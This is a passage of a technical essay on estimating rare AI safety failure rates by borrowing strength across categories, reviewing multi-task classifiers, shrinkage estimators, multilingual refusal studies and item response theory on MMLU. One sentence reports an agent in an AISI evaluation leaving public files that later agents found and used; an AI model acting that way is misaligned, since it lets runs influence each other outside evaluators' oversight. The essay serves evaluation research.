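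The number of source categories needed for diversity also depends on the form of the source heads. With linear heads, about as many categories as features can be enough, but Xu and Tewari prove that simple nonlinear heads can require a number that grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features, that means on the order of a thousand categories instead of about ten. This is because a flexible source head can compensate for a poor encoder, so a good fit to the source data is weaker evidence that the encoder is right. In their simulations, nonlinear source heads brought no significant gain over training on the target alone, and deeper ones appeared to do harm. Their theory allows the target's head to be more complex than the source heads, but it then needs more target data, which is scarce for a rare category.

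### Why the level needs target failures

For a rare failure, the head's formula is easiest to read in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = w\cdot h(x) + b$$

When $p(x)$ is small, it is approximately $e^{b}\,e^{w\cdot h(x)}$, so $b$ multiplies every prompt's risk by the same factor.

Suppose the source categories have provided perfect features and even the correct weights, so that only $b$ is unknown. At the maximum of the likelihood, the predicted probabilities over the tested prompts add up to the number of failures observed, $y$. This gives

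$$\hat b \approx \ln y - \ln \sum_i e^{w\cdot h(x_i)}$$

The second term contains no labels, so once the prompts are fixed, all the uncertainty comes from $\ln y$. As in direct counting, the standard error of $b$ is about $1/\sqrt{y}$ if failures are rare and independent. With four failures, it is 0.5. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.98, in each direction, so the rate is uncertain by a factor of $e^{0.98}$, or about 2.7, each way.

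The approximation is rough for such small counts, so the last column below gives the exact range for a Poisson count, the standard model for rare independent events.

| Failures observed | Standard error of $b$ | Approximate 95% factor each way | Exact 95% range, as a multiple of the observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite estimate of $b$ | none | none |
| 1 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.27 to 2.6 |
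| 11 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.50 to 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 to 1.2 |

Therefore, when the evaluator tests and forecasts on the same mix of prompts, estimating the level with perfect borrowed features is no more precise than counting directly.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves the general version. As data accumulate, the error in all the head's parameters shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of events, however many non-events there are. Having to estimate $w$ from the same data can only add to the uncertainty in $b$. Faletto and Bien (2023), in *Predicting Rare Events by Shrinking Towards Proportional Odds*, compare estimating $b$ when $w$ is known with estimating both together. Knowing $w$ improves the estimate of $b$, but the improvement they can guarantee vanishes as the event becomes rarer. They conclude that $b$ is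 difficult to estimate either way.

With no failures, the likelihood keeps rising as $b$ falls, so no finite value maximises it. Software often reports a number anyway, because it stops after a fixed number of steps or penalises large parameters. That number depends on the software's settings, so it is not a measured rate. A category with only a couple of failures is close to having the same problem. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) describes a simulation with two events in a million observations. When the researchers resampled the data 1,000 times to measure uncertainty, 110 of the samples gave no maximum-likelihood estimate. A number of that size is expected, because a resample leaves out both events about 13.5% of the time.

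A prior on $b$ can use the source categories' levels, as in partial pooling. Suppose log failure rates vary between categories with a standard deviation of 2, a factor of about seven in the rate. After just four target failures, the target's own data would get about 94% of the weight. With no failures, the prior matters far more, and the estimate's accuracy again depends on whether the target's rate is exchangeable with the source categories' rates.

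### Borrowing the weights as well

In the 2020 theorem, the target task reuses only the encoder and fits its own $w$. Four failures are too few to fit $w$. With 1,000 features, some set of weights will usually separate four failures perfectly from 100,000 other prompts, in which case the best-fitting $w$ has no finite value either.

Several statistical methods therefore share the weights too, but keep the constants separate. *High-dimensional transfer learning with unaligned ordinal responses* (2026) first pools the weights across source and target but gives the target its own thresholds, which play the role of $b$. It then corrects the target's parameters using a held-out half of the target data, so if there are four failures, each half gets about two. Faletto and Bien consider outcomes that form a sequence, such as seeing an advertisement, clicking on it and buying the product. Their method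 gives each step its own weights and penalises differences between neighbouring steps, so that data on the common early steps helps estimate the weights for the rare last one.

In *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) model the difference between two classes as a common part plus a random deviation in each domain. They combine the directions learned in different domains and set the constant from target data. But their constant minimises classification errors when both classes are equally common. It sets the boundary between failures and non-failures but doesn't estimate how often failures happen.

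Good weights can still help estimate the level indirectly, by identifying prompts that are more likely to fail. If ordinary prompts fail at 1 in 100,000 and $w\cdot h(x)$ is higher by 4.6 for some group of prompts, the formula gives that group a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Observing four failures would then take about 4,000 runs instead of 400,000. The evaluator estimates $b$ from this group and uses the features to calculate the rate for ordinary prompts. This works only if the weights are right. If the group is actually only ten times riskier than ordinary prompts, the calculated rate is ten times too low, and testing more prompts from the same group will not reveal the mistake.

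Sampling during training can also distort the level. Developers often discard most non-failures to save compute. Wang shows that this loses almost no precision as long as the remaining non-failures greatly outnumber the failures, but $b$ needs a correction. If training keeps every failure and 1% of the non-failures, the correction is to add $\ln 0.01$, or about −4.6, to $b$. Without it, the predicted probabilities of rare failures are about 100 times too high, although their ranking is unaffected.

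### Which assumptions a safety evaluation meets

The 2020 theorem assumes that inputs for every category come from the same distribution. This holds if an evaluation grades one set of transcripts for all categories, but not if the malware prompts come from one test and the deception scenarios from another. *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption for linear heads and squared loss. Its measure of diversity has two factors, which are how well the source heads cover the target's head and how well the source inputs cover the target's inputs. If the target's prompts are unlike any source prompt, the source data are generally uninformative even when the heads are identical. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, that training does not constrain the features where there are no training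 inputs.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues also allow examples within a category to depend on each other, as long as the dependence fades along the sequence. This dependence raises the amount of data needed before the guarantee applies, but does not slow improvement after that. The guarantee may not cover cases like AISI's, where one agent left public files that later agents found and used, because such files can affect much later runs.

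A hundred thousand labelled prompts easily meet the theorem's need for target labels when the head has ten parameters, however few of the prompts are failures. But the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the rate of a rare failure, because it bounds the average loss, which a mistake about a rare event barely changes. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, predicting 1 in a million for every prompt raises the average log loss by only 0.000014. With ten parameters and all constants set to 1, getting $\sqrt{C(F)/m}$ below that value takes about 50 billion target labels, while direct counting takes about 1.1 million runs for a 30% error. The real error may be far smaller than the bound. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) raises the related objection that the 2020 bound implies an error in the target model itself that shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/4}$, which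 is too slow for the paper's intended statistical inference. Even at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

Nobody knows whether safety failures have a true shared representation, but some recent methods tolerate departures from one. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) allows most tasks to be similar instead of identical and a small fraction to be arbitrary outliers. Its method is designed to do no worse than learning each task separately when transfer is unhelpful. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) estimates shared features when some whole tasks are contaminated or unrelated. These methods keep bad source tasks from distorting estimates for well-sampled categories. If the rare category is itself the outlier, they can do no better than an estimate from its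 own few failures.

Other, less prominent assumptions are also doubtful. The sharp rates of Cai and colleagues require equal sample sizes in all categories and a known number of shared features, but safety categories can differ in size by factors of thousands. The 2020 theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting encoder and heads. According to *Breaking New Ground in Multi-Task Transfer Learning* (PRECISE Center, 2025), a news item about University of Pennsylvania research, standard training methods can fail to find good shared solutions even in very simple settings.

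Diversity is the assumption an evaluator would most want to test. Zhang, Lee and colleagues show that transfer is generally impossible if the target's head depends on a direction that no source head uses. They also propose estimating diversity from data as the ratio of a given encoder's average error on the source categories to its error on the target. They prove that this estimate converges to the true value when the labels contain no noise, and expect it to be biased otherwise. Labels for rare failures are nearly all noise in this sense, because even a fairly risky prompt usually ends without a failure. With four failures, an evaluator could not tell whether a large target error came from a missing feature or from chance.

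## Experiments on classifiers with a head for each kind of harm

Engineers have built classifiers with a shared encoder and separate heads for chat messages, generated images, medical recalls and more. Most of these classifiers are detectors, and their builders score them by how many labels are right. The usual score is F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that really belong to the category, with recall, the share of the category's items that the classifier flags:

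$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over all categories, so a category with 24 examples counts as much as one with 35,000. Builders who want a high macro-F1 therefore work hard on the rare categories. Most of the methods they use also change the predicted probabilities, sometimes by a factor of a thousand.

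### Weighting the loss

Atalay and Yigit-Sert (2026), in *RecallRisk-BERT*, trained one network to sort 54,165 American recalls of medical devices by severity and by cause, with a head for each. Class I recalls, which can involve a risk of death, make up 7.9% of the records. Class II accounts for 87.5% and Class III, the mildest, for 4.6%. To stop Class II from dominating the training, they multiplied the loss on each record of class $i$ by

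$$w_i = \frac{N}{K\,n_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $K$ the number of classes and $n_i$ the number of records in the class. The weights come to 4.20, 0.38 and 7.30, so an error on a Class I record costs about 11 times as much as the same error on a Class II record.

At the minimum of a weighted loss, the predicted probability of each class is proportional to $w_i$ times the true probability. If a record has a 10% chance of being Class I and a 90% chance of being Class II, the weighted network should give it a 55% chance of being Class I. If the inputs carried no information, the network would give each class a probability of one third.

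For a head that predicts failure or no failure, giving failures $w$ times the weight of non-failures raises the constant $b$ by $\ln w$, much as discarding non-failures does. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a $w$ of about 100,000 multiplies the predicted odds by the same factor, so a head with uninformative features gives failure a probability of about one half. The evaluator can subtract $\ln w$ (here 11.5) afterwards, but the subtraction is exact only if training has reached the minimum of the loss, which is unlikely for a large network that stops after a few passes through the data.

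The weights $\lambda_k$ from the first section are less harmful. Each one multiplies the loss on a category's failures and non-failures equally, so it does not shift the category's predicted failure rate.

Focal loss, another common choice, replaces the usual $-\ln p$ with $-(1-p)^2 \ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. (The exponent can vary, but 2 is typical.) This makes easy examples count for less, but it also means that the prediction that minimizes the loss generally differs from the true probability. With two labels and no other weights, the best prediction for an event with a true probability of 1% is about 15%. For an event with a true probability of 1 in 100,000, it is about 1.5%, which is 1,500 times too high.

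Atalay and Yigit-Sert compared predicted with observed severity and found that the nine causes of recalls ranked almost identically on both. This is weak evidence that the weighting left the probabilities accurate. Their severity score equals 2 plus the probability of Class I minus the probability of Class III, so if the weights inflate both probabilities, the errors largely cancel. A network that gave every class a probability of one third would score 2, close to the true average of about 2.03.

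On a random split of the records, adding the second head raised macro-F1 for severity from 0.806 to 0.852 and lowered it for cause from 0.726 to 0.710. In two older kinds of network, the same change lowered the score for severity and raised it for cause. Choosing which tasks to train together is itself a research problem. When Atalay and Yigit-Sert trained on recalls from before May 2021 and tested on later ones, macro-F1 for severity was lower with both heads (0.458) than with one (0.494). This is the fairer test, because one recall can produce several records, and under the random split the network may have trained on records from the same recalls it was tested on.

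### Oversampling, and a limit it cannot move

A developer can also draw rare examples more often instead of weighting them. *InGuard* (2026), a safety filter for image generators, samples its training data by group so that ordinary images do not crowd out pornography, gore and protected characters. Drawing each failure $r$ times as often as each non-failure has the same effect on the probabilities as giving failures $r$ times the weight. A developer who also weights failures by $w$ has to subtract both $\ln r$ and $\ln w$ from the log-odds.

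Both methods reuse existing examples, so they can help only if the features already separate the rare category from the rest. Huynh, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition*, studied a case where the features apparently do not. Their network analyzes faces in video. A shared encoder feeds three heads, one for how pleasant and how aroused the person seems, one for eight expressions and one for twelve facial muscle movements. Although they used a class-weighted focal loss and oversampled the rare expressions, F1 was only about 0.11 for anger and for fear, compared with 0.44 for happiness.

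They then tried other remedies, including a loss that demands a wider margin for rare classes, a method for resolving conflicts between the heads during training, and a penalty that is larger for confusing dissimilar emotions. In a comparison on a single training run, none of these raised the score for either emotion above 0.13. The penalty improved the average over all eight expressions, but a version with an equal penalty for every confusion did just as well, so the gain did not come from accounting for which emotions resemble each other.

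Huynh and colleagues attribute the failure to how close anger and fear are on a map of pleasantness and arousal. The average angry face and the average fearful face are 0.054 apart, while the most distant pair of expressions is 1.142 apart. When they rebuilt the penalty to include muscle movements, which distinguish anger from fear much better, F1 for anger was 0.078, below the 0.107 it had with no penalty. They conclude that the encoder's features do not distinguish the two emotions, and that no way of penalizing errors can make up for this.

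I would separate that conclusion from the explanation by the map, which is shakier.

On a second dataset, AffectNet, anger and contempt are almost as close together (0.064), but their F1 scores are 0.44 and 0.53, and fear reaches 0.65. Closeness on the map therefore doesn't by itself make a classifier fail on a category. The study also did not test whether the encoder would have learned to distinguish fear from more real examples of it, rather than from more weight on the same ones.

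### Extra heads for threats and extremism

An auxiliary head is one a developer adds to change the features. In *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026) describe RAKSHAK, a system they built for a competition to classify chat messages from the online game World of Tanks. Two of the six categories had almost no examples, so the team added 16,225 toxic comments from Jigsaw, a public dataset of online comments, and 100 extremist messages written with the help of a language model.

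| Category | Original training messages | After additions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 34,797 | 34,797 |
| Insults | 5,925 | 12,425 |
| Other offensive | 1,874 | 9,814 |
| Hate and harassment | 279 | 1,586 |
| Threats | 60 | 538 |
| Extremism | 24 | 124 |

The main head chooses among all six categories. Two further heads each answer a yes-or-no question, whether the message is a threat and whether it is extremist. The training loss is

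$$L = L_{\text{focal}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{contrast}} + 2\,(L_{\text{threat}} + L_{\text{extremism}})$$

where $L_{\text{focal}}$ is the main head's loss and $L_{\text{contrast}}$ rewards the encoder for giving messages of the same category similar features. After training, Karki and colleagues discard the two extra heads, and the main head makes every prediction. The extra heads matter only through what they did to the encoder.

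A simpler network with focal loss and the 100 synthetic messages reached a macro-F1 of 0.525. Adding the Jigsaw comments raised it to 0.551, and switching to the full RAKSHAK design raised it to 0.588, which placed seventh among 35 teams. That switch added the extra heads, the contrastive term, and explanations by a larger language model, which were attached to 5,000 of the training messages. The explanations named the category, so the answer was partly available to the encoder in training but not at test time, when there were no explanations. Karki and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of the three changes produced the gain.

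RAKSHAK also gives no F1 for individual categories. The 3.7-point rise in macro-F1 is a total of about 22 points across six categories, and all of it may have come from categories other than threats and extremism. If the test messages had the same mix of categories as the training messages, at most about six were extremist. Finding four of six instead of three, with no false alarms, would alone raise macro-F1 by about two points. So RAKSHAK is weak evidence that separate heads help the rarest categories.

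The discarded heads might have been more useful than the main head for estimating rates. They use the ordinary log loss, and the factor of 2 multiplies each head's whole loss, so it doesn't shift the average prediction. The extremism head's average prediction should settle near 124 in 59,284, or 0.21%, which is 3.7 times the original frequency because of the synthetic messages. For threats, the ratio is 6.5. An evaluator who knows the counts can correct for this if the added examples resemble real ones, but the Jigsaw threats are mostly whole sentences, while players type fragments. The main head has the same altered mix, and focal loss also distorts its predictions.

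Other results on separate heads are a little more encouraging. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation filter for Singapore, has six heads for kinds of harm and a seventh that judges only whether a text is safe. Its developers found that the seventh consistently raised overall F1. Each category head also has two outputs, because a text that breaches the severe level of a category must also breach the mild one. Advertisers use a similar link between clicks and purchases. In medical imaging, *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging* (2026) reports that replacing a single head for all diagnoses with one for each type of scan raised macro-F1 on rare findings in magnetic resonance scans from 0.409 to 0.454.

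### How many examples a category needs

Categories of aviation accident reports vary much more in size. *Hierarchical Multi-label Classification for Fine-level Event Extraction from Aviation Accident Reports* (Zhao, Yan and Liu, 2024) uses about 62,600 reports that American investigators had coded by hand. The 1,432 detailed codes, such as one for a fault in a particular control system, are grouped under a few dozen broad ones. Of the detailed codes, 602 have fewer than ten reports.

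Their model borrows from the broad codes in three ways. It first predicts the broad codes and uses them to determine which words of the report to attend to. A penalty pulls the numbers that represent each detailed code towards those of its parent, which is shrinkage applied to a head instead of a rate. A second penalty compares the predictions with those expected from the broad codes. As the formula is written, this penalty always falls when a predicted probability rises, so it too would tend to inflate an estimated rate.

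Zhao and colleagues say that the most significant improvement came for codes with 50 to 200 reports. This improvement is relative to a version of their model without the two penalties. The result is different when they compare the full model with BERT, the standard language encoder they started from.

| Reports per code | BERT, macro-F1 | Full model, macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 0.436 | 0.480 | +10% |
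| 500 to 1,000 | 0.318 | 0.358 | +12% |
| 200 to 500 | 0.275 | 0.326 | +19% |
| 100 to 200 | 0.172 | 0.214 | +24% |
| 50 to 100 | 0.151 | 0.152 | +1% |
| 10 to 50 | 0.037 | 0.024 | −34% |

The relative gain grows as codes get rarer, down to about 100 reports, and then disappears. Below 50 reports, the borrowing made a very poor result worse (negative transfer), though both scores are so close to zero that neither model is useful there. BERT is an old encoder, and a stronger one might move the threshold. Still, 100 examples is far more than a safety evaluator has for a grave failure, and with that many, direct counting gives the rate to within about 10%.

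### Freezing the encoder and refitting the heads

With only a few target examples, the natural choice is to freeze the encoder and fit only a small head. Developers disagree about whether this is good enough, though each could be right about their own encoder. *LionGuard 2* trains its heads on frozen features, after a pilot on 31,000 sentences in which fine-tuning larger models did no better. *InGuard* retrains the whole encoder because, its developers argue, the original features describe images in general and not what makes them unsafe.

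Refitting the head can also correct probabilities distorted by training with weights, oversampling or focal loss. After that training, the developer freezes the encoder and refits the head with the plain log loss on a sample drawn from $D$. The number of failures in the sample still limits the precision of the estimated rate.

The most careful recent experiment with frozen features concerns languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. On average the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Chinese, and 43.9% in six with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. To find out whether the models fail to recognise the harm or recognise it and answer anyway, they built a classifier from the models' activations, the internal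 numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt:

1. For each well-resourced language, average the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, and take the difference. This gives ten directions.
2. Describe each prompt by ten features, its coordinates in the space that these directions span.
3. Fit a logistic head to the ten features, using the well-resourced languages and a few labelled prompts from the target language.
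4. Choose the score above which a prompt counts as harmful.

Even a single direction, pooled from the ten languages, ranked prompts well in the others. In most languages, a random harmful prompt had a better than 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one. The scores were lower, however, so a cut-off chosen on the original ten languages could miss harmful prompts. Adjusting the cut-off with one or two labelled examples of each kind from the target language often improved F1.

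Aziz and colleagues also added examples from one low-resource language and tested the head on another.

| Model | F1, same language | F1, different language |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama | 0.804 | 0.628 |

Gemma performs about equally well whichever language the examples come from, but Llama does much worse when they are in a different language from the test prompts. Each language's test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so a classifier that called every prompt harmful would get an F1 of about 0.70, which is higher than Llama's cross-language average.

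These conditions favour transfer because the prompts are machine translations of the same English originals, so the harms are the same in every language. On a benchmark with locally written Indonesian prompts, information hazards were the hardest area for all three models, and leaks of private data and misleading information were among the harms behind most of the errors. A single notion of harmfulness evidently covers some kinds of harm better than others, and transferring to a new kind of harm is closer to a safety evaluator's problem than transferring to a new language.

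The head was also useful in practice, though relying only on data from other languages can make results worse. Aziz and colleagues used the head to decide when to push a model's activations towards refusal. For Llama, the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 26.6 to 19.0 points with a head fitted only on well-resourced languages. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language, the gap grew to 41.5 points.

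These experiments don't estimate how often a model fails, because classifying a prompt as harmful doesn't show whether the model will comply with it. Qwen refused 89.5% of the harmful prompts in English and 4.4% of their Amharic translations, yet the calibrated head classified 83.6% of the translations as harmful. The head's probabilities also assume equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the head's constant term needs a correction of about −6.9.

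### Why F1 cannot stand in for a rate

To test how well this architecture estimates rare harms, a researcher could take a harm whose rate is known, hide most of its labels, train the heads together and compare the estimated rate with the true one. A brief search found no study that does this. The closest is *Multi-Label Quantification* (Moreo, 2022), which covers estimating how common each class is in an unlabelled sample. In its experiments, methods that use the dependencies between classes were much more accurate than separate estimates. But that result is for classes in general, and, as with Stein's estimator, estimates can improve overall while getting worse for a single rare class.

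A high F1 is not enough, because it does not distinguish between misses, which lower an estimated rate, and false alarms, which raise it. The number of items a classifier flags equals the true number times recall divided by precision. For example, the test set for the random split of the medical recalls had 859 Class I records, and the counts below follow from the precision and recall that Atalay and Yigit-Sert report.

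| Classifier | F1 for Class I | Records flagged as Class I | Error in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 90.6% | 739 | −14% |
| Network with two heads | 89.8% | 861 | +0.2% |
| Network with one head | 87.4% | 919 | +7% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 84.3% | 626 | −27% |

The classifier with the best F1 estimates the rate less accurately than two of the others. The network with two heads gives an almost exact estimate, but only because its 87 misses and 89 false alarms happen to almost cancel. If Class I records were ten times rarer and the network made errors at the same rates, it would flag about twice as many records as are actually Class I.

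F1 also depends on how common the harm is in the test set. If Gemma's F1 of 0.912 reflects equal precision and recall, the classifier wrongly flags about 10% of harmless prompts. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the same classifier would flag about 100 harmless prompts for every harmful one, and its F1 would fall to about 0.02.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run on data like RAKSHAK's, where insults make up 13.8% of the original messages, but its value depends on how the researcher hides the labels. If the researcher keeps the labels on a random 1% of messages, about 59 labeled insults remain at the right frequency, and the shared heads' estimate has to be more accurate than a direct count, whose error is about 12%. If the researcher instead removes all but 59 of the insults and keeps every other message, the head would learn a rate of about 0.16%, and the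 experiment would mostly measure that mistake. The experiment is hardly practical for a harm as rare as 1 in 100,000, because the researcher would first have to measure the true rate by direct counting.

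## Tests that hide known scores and predict them from other domains

Borrowing is much easier to test on ordinary performance scores, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, than on failure rates. Evaluators have already measured thousands of performance scores, so a researcher can hide some, estimate them from the rest and compare the estimates with the actual scores.

### Error rates for small groups

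Khodak and colleagues built SureMap to estimate how often an AI system makes mistakes for different groups of people. Splitting the records by race, sex and age at once leaves some groups with very little data. SureMap treats each group's true error rate as a sum of effects. With only sex and age, its basic version is

$$\mu_g = \tau_0\,\zeta + \tau_{\text{sex}}\,\zeta_{\text{sex}(g)} + \tau_{\text{age}}\,\zeta_{\text{age}(g)} + \tau_{\text{both}}\,\zeta_g$$

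Each $\zeta$ is an unknown effect drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each $\tau$ sets how large that kind of effect tends to be. All groups share $\zeta$, all women share one sex effect, everyone over 64 shares one age effect, and $\zeta_g$ belongs to a single group. The estimate for a small group of older women can therefore use data from younger women through the sex effect and from older men through the age effect. An evaluator of AI failures could use the kind of harm and the kind of task in the same way.

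SureMap then takes the most probable $\mu_g$ given the observed rates, so groups with fewer records borrow more. It chooses the $\tau$ values by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE, hence the name), which is proportional to

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{v}\,(\hat\mu_g - y_g)^2 \;-\; d \;+\; 2\sum_g \frac{\partial \hat\mu_g}{\partial y_g}$$

Here $y_g$ is the observed rate in group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of records, $v$ is the variance of a single record and $d$ is the number of groups. The first sum grows when the estimates move away from the data, and the last grows when they follow the data and its noise too closely. For raw rates, the first sum is zero and the last term is $2d$, so the total is $d$, which is their expected error in Stein's original setting. The formula estimates the error without holding back any data, which matters when data are scarce.

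To test SureMap, Khodak and colleagues treated a large dataset as the whole population. They took each group's average over all its records as its true value and left out groups with fewer than 40 records. They drew many smaller samples and measured how far each method's estimates were from the true values. One dataset held about 100,000 hospital records, and another used a Llama 3 model's guesses about people's incomes. On both, SureMap was significantly more accurate than every competing method, with the largest gains for small groups. On speech recognition, it did about as well as a variant of James–Stein shrinkage.

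SureMap can also use results from other users of the same AI system. Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data and estimated its error rates in 50 other American states and territories, using a tenth of each one's data. Adding results from the other states typically halved the estimation error compared with raw rates. It made the estimates worse in two of the 50.

Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, which can make conclusions about fairness too optimistic. SureMap also uses the same variance $v$ for every group, which is a problem for rare failures. If most categories have failure rates near 10%, $v$ is about 0.09. The true variance for a category with a rate of 0.1% is about 0.001, so SureMap would treat its data as 90 times noisier than they are and pull its estimate much too far towards those of the other categories.

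### A trait for each domain

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, apply the multi-task design, with one shared part and a separate part for each task, to measurement. Their data, from an archived public leaderboard, record how 4,272 language models answered 13,232 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. They treat each of the 56 subjects they kept as a domain, and aim to score every model more accurately in each domain by using their data from the other 55.

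They start from item response theory, which educational testers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that model $i$ correctly answers item (question) $j$ in domain $t$ is

$$P(y_{itj}=1) = \sigma(a_{tj}\,\theta_{it} + d_{tj})$$

The trait $\theta_{it}$ is the model's ability in the domain. The easiness $d_{tj}$ is the log-odds that a model of average ability gets the item right. The discrimination $a_{tj}$, which cannot be negative, measures how strongly success depends on ability. The same formula could describe failures, with $y=1$ for a failure, $\theta$ for a model's tendency to fail and $d$ for how common failure is on the prompt.

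The data alone do not determine the scale of $\theta$, because doubling every trait and halving every $a$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Xie and colleagues therefore require the traits in each domain to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across models.

They also define a general trait $\theta_G$, which gives each model one score that is as close as possible, on average, to its traits in all the domains. If $r$ is the correlation between two sets of traits, the distance between them is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, the sine of the angle between them when each set is drawn as an arrow. The distance is 0 for identical traits and 1 for unrelated ones. The method then minimises

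$$\sum_t \frac{L_t}{J_t} \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \sin(\theta_G, \theta_t)$$

where $L_t$ measures how badly the model fits the answers in domain $t$ and $J_t$ is the number of items there. Dividing by $J_t$ stops large domains from dominating the general trait. The penalty $\lambda$ controls the borrowing. With $\lambda$ at zero, the method estimates each domain separately, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, all domains end up with the same traits, which is complete pooling.

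The sine penalty suits domains that differ greatly from the general trait. The sine rises steeply near zero and flattens at larger angles, so the penalty can reduce small differences from the trait to zero but shrinks large ones less. A heavy-tailed prior treats unusual failure rates similarly.

### What the error bound promises

Let $N$ be the number of models, $J$ the total number of items, and $h$ the largest distance between any domain's true trait and the general trait. With a suitable $\lambda$, and leaving out constants, Xie and colleagues prove that the typical error in a domain's traits is at most

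$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{1}{\min(N,J)}} + h,\;\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{\min(N,J_t)}}\right\}$$

The first expression is the bound for complete pooling, which uses all $J$ items but adds a bias of up to $h$. The second is the bound for estimating the domain separately. The method achieves the smaller of the two without requiring the value of $h$. Xie and colleagues also prove that in some cases, such as when $N$ is comparable to $J$ and the domains are of similar size, no method can improve on this rate.

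The table below applies the formula to four cases. The formula leaves out constants, so only comparisons within a row mean much. The last row is a hypothetical safety evaluation with as many models as AISI tested.

| Case | Models | Items in the domain | Bound, domain alone | Bound, complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest domain in the simulations | 100 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.10 + $h$ |
| Smallest MMLU subject | 4,272 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.02 + $h$ |
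| Median MMLU subject | 4,272 | 173 | 0.08 | 0.02 + $h$ |
| Safety category | 7 | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.38 + $h$ |

For the safety category, the bound shows no gain from borrowing from other categories, however similar they are. The method has to estimate each item's easiness and discrimination as well as the traits, and it has only one response per model for each item. Seven responses give little information about an item, and adding items from other categories does not help, because each one adds two unknowns. According to the bound, borrowing can help only when there are more models than items in the domain.

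Because $h$ is the distance of the most unusual domain, one outlier weakens the guarantee for all the others. The largest estimated distance on MMLU is 0.749, which makes the bound for complete pooling far worse than the bound for any subject alone. Ignoring constants, the theorem's guarantee on MMLU is therefore no better than the one for separate estimation.

In simulations, the method did better than its bound. Xie and colleagues generated answers from 100 artificial models in 18 domains of 50 to 100 items, so they knew the true traits. They repeated this 100 times at each of five levels of difference between domains, with the most unusual domain about 0.1 to 0.5 from the general trait. Separate estimation was substantially worse than the new method at every level. Complete pooling did about as well as the new method at 0.1 and 0.2 but was clearly worse from 0.3 onwards. Choosing $\lambda$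 by cross-validation was enough to get these gains. Cross-validation hides some of the answers and keeps the value of $\lambda$ that best predicts them.

However, the simulated items were close to ideal. Their easiness ranged from −1 to 1, so an average model had a 27% to 73% chance of answering each one correctly, and at those rates every response provides a lot of information.

### Results on 56 subjects

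On the real data, the models rank in nearly the same order on most subjects. The median distance from the general trait is 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.99. The table shows some subjects from across the range. The last column gives the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models.

| Subject | Distance from the general trait | Correlation implied by the distance | Rank correlation |
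|---|---|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Computer security | 0.115 | 0.99 | 0.981 |
| High school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.92 | 0.886 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.562 | 0.83 | 0.901 |
| Global facts | 0.572 | 0.82 | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.749 | 0.66 | 0.442 |

A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to its place in college mathematics. Part of that distance may be noise, because half of the models with a recorded size are small, at about 7 billion parameters, and may have guessed at many of the questions. The penalty, however, makes distances look smaller than they are.

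The quantitative subjects, including college mathematics, high school mathematics and both levels of physics, depart from the general trait in a similar direction. Data from one of these subjects could probably improve estimates for the others a lot, but the method shares information between domains only through the one general trait. Xie and colleagues suggest adding intermediate traits for such clusters. Estimating a rare failure that resembles two or three others and little else would also require intermediate traits.

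Compared with the new method, complete pooling moves 271 models down the overall ranking by more than 1,000 places, and their median rank falls from 234 to 1,399. Complete pooling makes every subject share one order of models, and questions that separate good models from bad ones within a subject may not fit that order. The pooled method then sets those questions' discrimination to zero, so they have no effect on the ranking. It excludes 30% of all questions this way, compared with 19.6% under the new method, and the models that drop furthest are those that did especially well on the excluded questions.

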